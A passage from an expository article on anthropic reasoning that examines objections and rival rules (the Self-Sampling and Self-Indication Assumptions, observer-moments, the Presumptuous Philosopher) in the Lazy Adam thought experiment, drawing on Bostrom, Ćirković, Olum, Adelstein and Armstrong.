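Adam would also have to be extremely sure of many-worlds. Bostrom pointed out that any chance of its being false would produce some shift towards the deer, and Mallah accepted this but expected the shift to be very small. It would be small if Adam's confidence in many-worlds stayed the same, but under SSA his birth rank is also evidence about physics. Suppose the deer branches have 1% of the weight and every other branch leads to 2 billion people. Only about one observer in a billion, by weight, then belongs to a first couple. If there is just one world, there is a 1% chance that the first couple are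 the only observers who ever live. Adam's birth rank therefore favours a single world by a factor of about 10 million. Even if he started with a 1 in 1,000 chance that many-worlds was false, he would end up with odds of about 10,000 to 1 that it is false and that a deer is coming.

The same holds for the trillion planets. They remove the prediction if Adam knows that they exist, but SSA magnifies even a modest doubt about their existence.

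Bostrom and Mallah both believed that physics could not settle the matter. Bostrom thought that dismissing the puzzle because many-worlds might be true was no better than dismissing it because Adam and Eve probably never existed. Mallah agreed, since he thought the deer prediction was correct for a world with only one Adam.

### Must the future already be settled?

The philosopher John Leslie, a leading defender of the Doomsday argument, rejected the result for a different reason. Bostrom reports that Leslie thought Eve should not regard the risk of pregnancy as negligible, because the world is indeterministic. Leslie held that SSA reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant parts of the future are at least "as good as determined".

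When someone draws ball number 1, the urn already contains either one ball or a hundred. But if nothing yet determines whether Eve will conceive, one might think there is no fact about how many people will ever live, and so no definite group of people for Adam and Eve to be a sample of.

Bostrom disagrees that determinism is relevant. He adds that even if it were, we could still judge SSA by what it would imply for someone who knew the world was deterministic. Adam would still expect the deer, and his expectation would look no more sensible.

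Leslie's condition already holds in Eve's Card Trick and in the variant with pi that Pereira describes, so his objection does not remove the strange predictions in those cases. The objection would help most with Quantum Joe, whose digit is undetermined until the device produces it.

The number of future people can also be a fact without being determined. To answer critics who would not count future observers in the same way as present ones, Ćirković appeals to B-theories of time, on which the past, present and future are equally real. On such a theory, Adam's descendants either exist later in time or do not, even if nothing about the present determines which. Leslie's objection therefore requires an open future as well as indeterministic laws.

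### Whether the plan would be carried out

Ćirković's other objections concern Adam's confidence in the setup. Bostrom credits him with suggesting that "coherence gaps" between what the characters must know and what anyone could know make the cases somewhat less troubling. Besides his reply that realistic numbers would only hide the oddity, Bostrom points out that adding details to the story can restore the large shifts. For example, the characters might have spent years checking every condition and have several independent lines of evidence for each.

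In a 2004 article that Adelstein discusses, Ćirković makes a bolder proposal, comparing Adam to a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather. Since the traveller exists, we can be sure that something will stop him, however well he prepares. Ćirković argues that Adam should likewise expect something to stop him from having billions of descendants. Even if no deer comes, he should expect the plan to fail at some point.

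SSA supports expecting the plan to fail, instead of expecting a deer, whenever Adam has any real doubt about the plan, since infertility or a change of heart would explain his birth rank as well as a deer would. But this only replaces one improbable expectation with another, and Adelstein has four answers to it.

One is a case in which the improbable event is the most likely way for the population to stay small. A device will destroy the world if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. Civilisation faces few other threats and would otherwise last a very long time. If the explosion would keep the total at 200 billion people instead of 200 trillion, the Self-Sampling Assumption raises the odds of a 47 from 49 to 1 against to about 20 to 1 in favour. This is the most damaging of the four answers because nobody in it needs Adam's near certainty and the prediction conflicts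 with a known chance, as it did for Joe.

Two of the others defend the use of far-fetched cases. The first is that we can imagine people who know their world in great detail, perhaps because its physics is very simple or because God has revealed it to them. They might be justified in trusting the setup even if it was a deception, and Adelstein thinks they still should not expect the bizarre coincidence. The second is that it doesn't matter whether anyone could be justified in such trust. Similarly, someone who was certain of a proposition should accept an even bet on it, even if no one is ever entitled to complete certainty.

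The last answer has an oddity that Adelstein also finds in UN++. Adam and Eve have just formed a firm intention to have a child, yet they must now expect not to have one because the child would have so many descendants.

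## Rules that remove the prediction

Adam is confident that the deer will come because, under SSA, he was certain to be among the first two people if it comes but had only a one in a billion chance of being among them if it doesn't. Bostrom's own revision of SSA removes the prediction by making both probabilities 1. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) keeps SSA's original probabilities but first raises the odds of the larger population by a factor of a billion, which offsets the difference between them.

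### Sampling moments instead of people

In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom notes that SSA uses information about which observer we are but not about where we are in our lives. He therefore divides each observer into brief time-segments called observer-moments. Under his Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if our present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

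For example, Mr. Amnesiac is the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and his amnesia prevents him from keeping track. Two thirds of his moments are in Room 1, so he should always be two-thirds confident that he is there. He can't get this answer from SSA, because he already knows which observer he is.

Sampling observer-moments instead of observers doesn't by itself remove the prediction that a deer will come. When all moments belong to one reference class and people live for similar lengths of time, the first couple's share of the moments is still a billion times smaller if no deer comes than if one does. The prediction disappears only when Bostrom lets different moments have different reference classes. He tries this out on a new version of the Incubator.

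The machine again tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one observer, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark, then an hour in the light with a mirror. We can count each hour of an observer's life as one moment. An observer sees that his beard is black. How confident should he be that the coin fell heads?

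If all the moments share a class, the moment of knowing that one's beard is black is one of two if the coin fell tails, and one of four if it fell heads. The black-bearded man's credence in heads should then drop to a third. With larger numbers, the same shift makes Adam confident that a deer will appear. If instead the moments in the dark form one class and the moment of knowing that one's beard is black forms another, his credence in heads stays at one half, because every moment in the second class is one of knowing that one's beard is black, whichever way the coin fell.

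Adam can do the same with the moments at which he and Eve know that they are the first two people. If those moments share no class with any later person's, everyone in the class is among the first two whether or not a deer comes:

P(deer | among the first two) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 1) = 0.0001

The number of descendants no longer appears in the calculation, so Adam gains nothing by planning to have more of them.

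### Why Bostrom thinks this is permitted

One objection is that the observer in the Incubator could work out in the dark what to believe when the lights come on. Everyone in the dark has a black beard if the coin fell tails, and half of them do if it fell heads. On the supposition that his own beard is black, his credence in tails is therefore two thirds with either reference class. When we learn that a supposition is true, we normally adopt the credence we had on that supposition, so the observer would have to become two-thirds confident of tails once he sees that his beard is black.

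Bostrom replies that the observer loses information as well as gaining it when the lights come on. In the dark he knew that his present moment was one in which he didn't know his beard colour, and this is no longer true. "This observer-moment has a black beard" also refers to a different moment when he thinks it later. His new evidence is not just his old evidence plus the colour of his beard, so the usual rule for updating doesn't require him to assign a probability of two thirds.

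This can't be enough by itself to suspend the usual rule. Anyone who learns something is no longer in a moment of not knowing it, so nobody would ever have to update. The lost information matters here only if the dark and lit moments belong to different classes, and the objector denies that they do. Bostrom claims only that his argument makes separate classes permissible. His reason for adopting them is to avoid predictions like Adam's, and he doesn't consider even this reason conclusive, so the universal class remains permissible too.

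### How narrow the class can be

If Adam may leave his descendants out of his reference class, he might go further and include only moments that he couldn't tell apart from his own. Bostrom rejects this minimal class because it would undo his argument from cosmology. In that argument, we test theories of a very large universe by the fraction of observers who would see what we see. If our class contains only moments with exactly our evidence, that fraction is 100% on every such theory, so we can't use our observations to choose between them.

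In his smaller example, one theory puts black-bearded people in two of three rooms and a white-bearded person in the third, and an equally probable theory reverses the numbers. Everyone knows the colour of their own beard, and yours is black. You should be two-thirds confident of the first theory, but with the minimal class you would stay at one half.

Bostrom argues in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, the book's final chapter, that cosmology doesn't need a reference class much wider than the minimal one. Deluded observers measure all sorts of values for a physical constant, but accurate observers' measurements cluster around the true value. Including moments slightly different from our own is therefore enough to tell rival theories apart, so Adam could test theories of the universe without putting his descendants in his reference class. Bostrom regards an argument as more scientific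 the less it depends on the choice of class. The Lazy Adam argument works only with a very inclusive class, which he says we are under "no rational obligation" to adopt.

Bostrom has no complete principle for deciding who belongs in a reference class. In the three rooms, a black-bearded person's class has to include white-bearded people who know their colour, but in the Incubator it has to exclude such a person. He tentatively suggests grouping moments in which people apply the same rule of reasoning. People in the three rooms are all still trying to work out which theory is true, whereas Adam's descendants already know how his plan turned out and have nothing to estimate. But Bostrom admits it is hard to say when two people are applying the same rule.

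He expects that some freedom of choice will always remain, as it does with prior probabilities. Strangely, two reasonable people in Adam's position, with the same evidence and the same views about deer, could then have credences of 0.0001 and 0.99999 that a deer will come.

### Giving more weight to larger populations

Under SIA, one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The usual version multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies.

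Before taking his birth rank into account, Adam therefore gives the deer a weight of 2 and its absence a weight of 2 billion. The odds against the deer rise from 10,000 to 1 to 10 trillion to 1. He then takes into account that he is one of the first two people, which multiplies the odds in the deer's favour by a billion and returns them to 10,000 to 1 against:

P(deer | exists, among the first two) = (0.0001 × 2 × 1) / (0.0001 × 2 × 1 + 0.9999 × 2,000,000,000 × 0.000000001) = 0.0001

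The cancellation is exact for any population. If N people will ever live, SIA contributes a factor of N, and the chance of being among the first two is 2/N, so the product is always 2. Quantum Joe's credence in a zero likewise returns to 10%. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković credit Dennis Dieks with first using this idea against the Doomsday argument, and Kopf and colleagues with first showing that the cancellation is exact.

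With SIA, we also don't need to decide whether Adam's descendants belong in his reference class. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) gives an example with chimpanzees. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans on heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. Under SSA alone, a human should be 99% confident of heads if chimpanzees are in her reference class, and 50% confident if they aren't. With SIA, she should be 50% confident in either case.

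Olum describes an experiment very similar to Lazy Adam to show that SIA is more than a convenient correction. An experimenter chooses ten people at random from a large pool of volunteers and puts them in numbered rooms. The person in room 10 then tosses a coin and calls it. If the call is right, the experiment ends, and if it is wrong, the experimenter fills another 990 rooms from the pool. Nobody in the first ten rooms has any reason to expect a correct call.

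Olum has to change the experiment to reproduce SSA's answer. The experimenter must know in advance whether the call will be right, and must have guaranteed you a place either way. If the call will be right, she puts you in one of the first ten rooms. Otherwise, she puts you at random in one of the thousand. Finding yourself in the first ten is then excellent evidence of a correct call. But she can't give everyone this guarantee, because a correct call leaves room for only ten people. Olum thinks SSA wrongly treats each of us as if we had been guaranteed a place.

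The comparison depends on treating people who might have existed like volunteers waiting to be chosen. Bostrom and Ćirković see no reason why anyone should think a larger population more likely merely because they exist. They think the best argument for SIA is that it removes the Doomsday argument and cases like Lazy Adam.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The main objection to SIA from Bostrom and Ćirković is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which are equally plausible on all other grounds. One implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. SIA implies that the philosopher is right,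 which Bostrom and Ćirković consider close to a reductio.

Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories start out equally probable, but suggests that they may not. You would probably refuse to give a stranger a dollar in return for ten tomorrow, and would still refuse if he promised ten million. Your credence that he will pay must therefore fall at least as fast as his promise grows. Olum says that perhaps a theory should likewise become less probable in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes.

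Bostrom and Ćirković answer that simplicity in science means fewer independent assumptions, not less matter, and that cosmologists have no aversion to enormous universes. They construct a second case in which both theories imply a universe of the same size, but one implies a trillion times more observers, so a penalty for size makes no difference. The philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 that an experiment will favour the more populous theory, and loses. Although the experiment had only a one in a million chance of being misleading, he still gives the other theory only a one in a million chance of being true, and he gladly makes the same bet when the experiment is repeated.

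Penalising theories for their number of observers would deal with this second case, but it would also cancel the effect of SIA. Adam would divide the probability of a larger population by the same factor that SIA multiplies it by, so he would expect the deer again.

In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein defends the philosopher directly, partly with arguments he credits to a 2022 thesis by Carlsmith. One is that nobody should be certain of SIA, so even its supporters should take the experiment seriously. If the philosopher is 90% confident of SIA and would otherwise consider the two theories equally likely, averaging gives him 95% confidence in the theory SIA favors, so he still has plenty of reason to do the experiment. But the same uncertainty is a problem in Adam's case. If he is 90% confident of SIA and gives the remaining 10% to SSA with the universal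 class, his credence in the deer is about 10%, a thousand times its ordinary probability.

Adelstein also argues that SIA makes us confident only about past events that led to many people, never about future events that would. Eve's Card Trick shows that the condition is slightly different: SIA greatly raises the probability of a hypothesis only when, as far as one knows, one might be among the extra people. The shuffle is already over, but SIA leaves the probability of the queen of spades at 1 in 52 because Eve knows that she was born before anyone the plan would produce.

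Another defence is that SSA also leads to presumptuous conclusions. If archaeologists found strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans just like us, a philosopher who accepts SSA could dismiss it because we would then be unlikely to have been born so late.

Adelstein's most direct argument for the philosopher involves a googolplex (an unimaginably large number) of eggs. Either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If everyone had spent a few seconds thinking inside their egg, anyone who hatched would have strong evidence that all the eggs did. Adelstein thinks those few seconds can't make a difference, so people who never had them should draw the same conclusion. A supporter of SSA can disagree, because people who think inside eggs are already observers, and under SSA those who hatch should therefore favour the hypothesis that all the eggs did. Without those seconds,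 the eggs that never hatch contain no observers to compare oneself with.

Full non-indexical conditioning has a similar drawback. Under this rule, one updates on everything one knows, including every memory, except who, where or when one is. Someone with exactly Adam's memories exists whether or not a deer comes later, so his credence stays at 1 in 10,000 without any choice of reference class. But *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) finds that when applied to life elsewhere in the universe, the rule leads to conclusions like the Presumptuous Philosopher's. The paper's own alternative brings back a reference class. The choice of class doesn't affect its conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question, but it would affect them in Lazy Adam.

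### Does only SIA escape?

Adelstein argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to expect the deer to appear. If a larger population doesn't make my existence more probable, then learning that I was born early must favour a smaller one, since in a small population I was bound to be early. He thinks people who restrict the reference class are ignoring this evidence.

To make it harder to ignore, he imagines an Adam who doesn't know who he is, what year it is, or that he is the first human. This Adam rejects SIA and thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total number of humans to 10 billion. Then a voice from the heavens tells him that he is Adam, the first human. He was certain to be the first human if there is only ever one, and had a 1 in 10 billion chance of it otherwise, so he should now be almost sure that he will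 have no descendants.

God could then tell him that he will have a wife and billions of offspring unless twenty coins all land heads. The chance of twenty heads is about one in a million. If the coins alone decide between one person and 10 billion, SSA gives odds of more than 9,000 to 1 that they will all land heads.

Narrowing the reference class doesn't help this Adam before he hears the voice. As far as he knows, he could be one of the later people, in a state just like his present one. Even Bostrom's minimal class includes moments that he can't tell apart from his own.

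On one view, Adam should keep his 50% credence in the large population after he hears the voice. Adelstein, who cites a 2020 dissertation by Builes for a similar view, objects that this breaks the basic rule of probability that you shouldn't expect evidence to move your credence in a particular direction. If Adam learns that he isn't the first human, his credence rises to 100%. If it stays at 50% when he learns that he is, his expected final credence is 75%, so it should have been higher than 50% to begin with.

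Bostrom's point about the Incubator can answer this. Bostrom and Adelstein can agree that before the voice tells Adam his place in history, he should think he will almost certainly have no descendants if he turns out to be the first human. They disagree about whether he must still think so once he knows that he is the first. Adelstein treats the voice as ordinary new evidence. On Bostrom's view, learning his place in history may put Adam's present moment in a different reference class, so his earlier conditional credence doesn't bind him.

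Adam can lose money this way. Before the voice, he would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if the first human has no descendants, with a refund if he turns out not to be the first human. If his credence is back at one half after the voice, he will sell the ticket for 50 cents, losing about 50 cents whether or not he has descendants. Adelstein therefore has the stronger argument about this Adam, unless there is an independent reason to treat hearing the voice differently from other learning.

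But the original Adam has always known that he is the first man. He never had the earlier credence, so nobody can exploit a change in it. To extend the argument to him, Adelstein needs the premise that a period of ignorance makes no difference to what Adam should believe afterwards. Adelstein relies on a similar premise when he says a few seconds of thought inside an egg can't matter. Someone who accepts ordinary updating but rejects this premise can reject both SIA and the prediction that the deer will appear.

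Armstrong's decision theory covers what Adam should do instead of what he should believe, and under it, what he should do depends on whether he went through this period of ignorance. In *Anthropic decision theory VI*, Adam and Eve have a 50% chance of pregnancy, and Armstrong offers selfish people two coupons. One pays Adam and Eve £1 each if they have no descendants, and the other pays them £1 each if they have trillions of trillions. An Adam who has always known who he is values the coupons equally. If everyone begins life fully rational but without knowing who they are, they all greatly prefer the first coupon, since they would probably not be Adam or Eve in the larger population. Once they learn who they are, they start valuing the coupons equally unless they have committed in advance to their earlier valuation. Armstrong thinks they should keep that valuation if someone could profit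 from the change. By the same reasoning, a selfish Adam who has always known that he is first should bet on the deer only at odds of 10,000 to 1.
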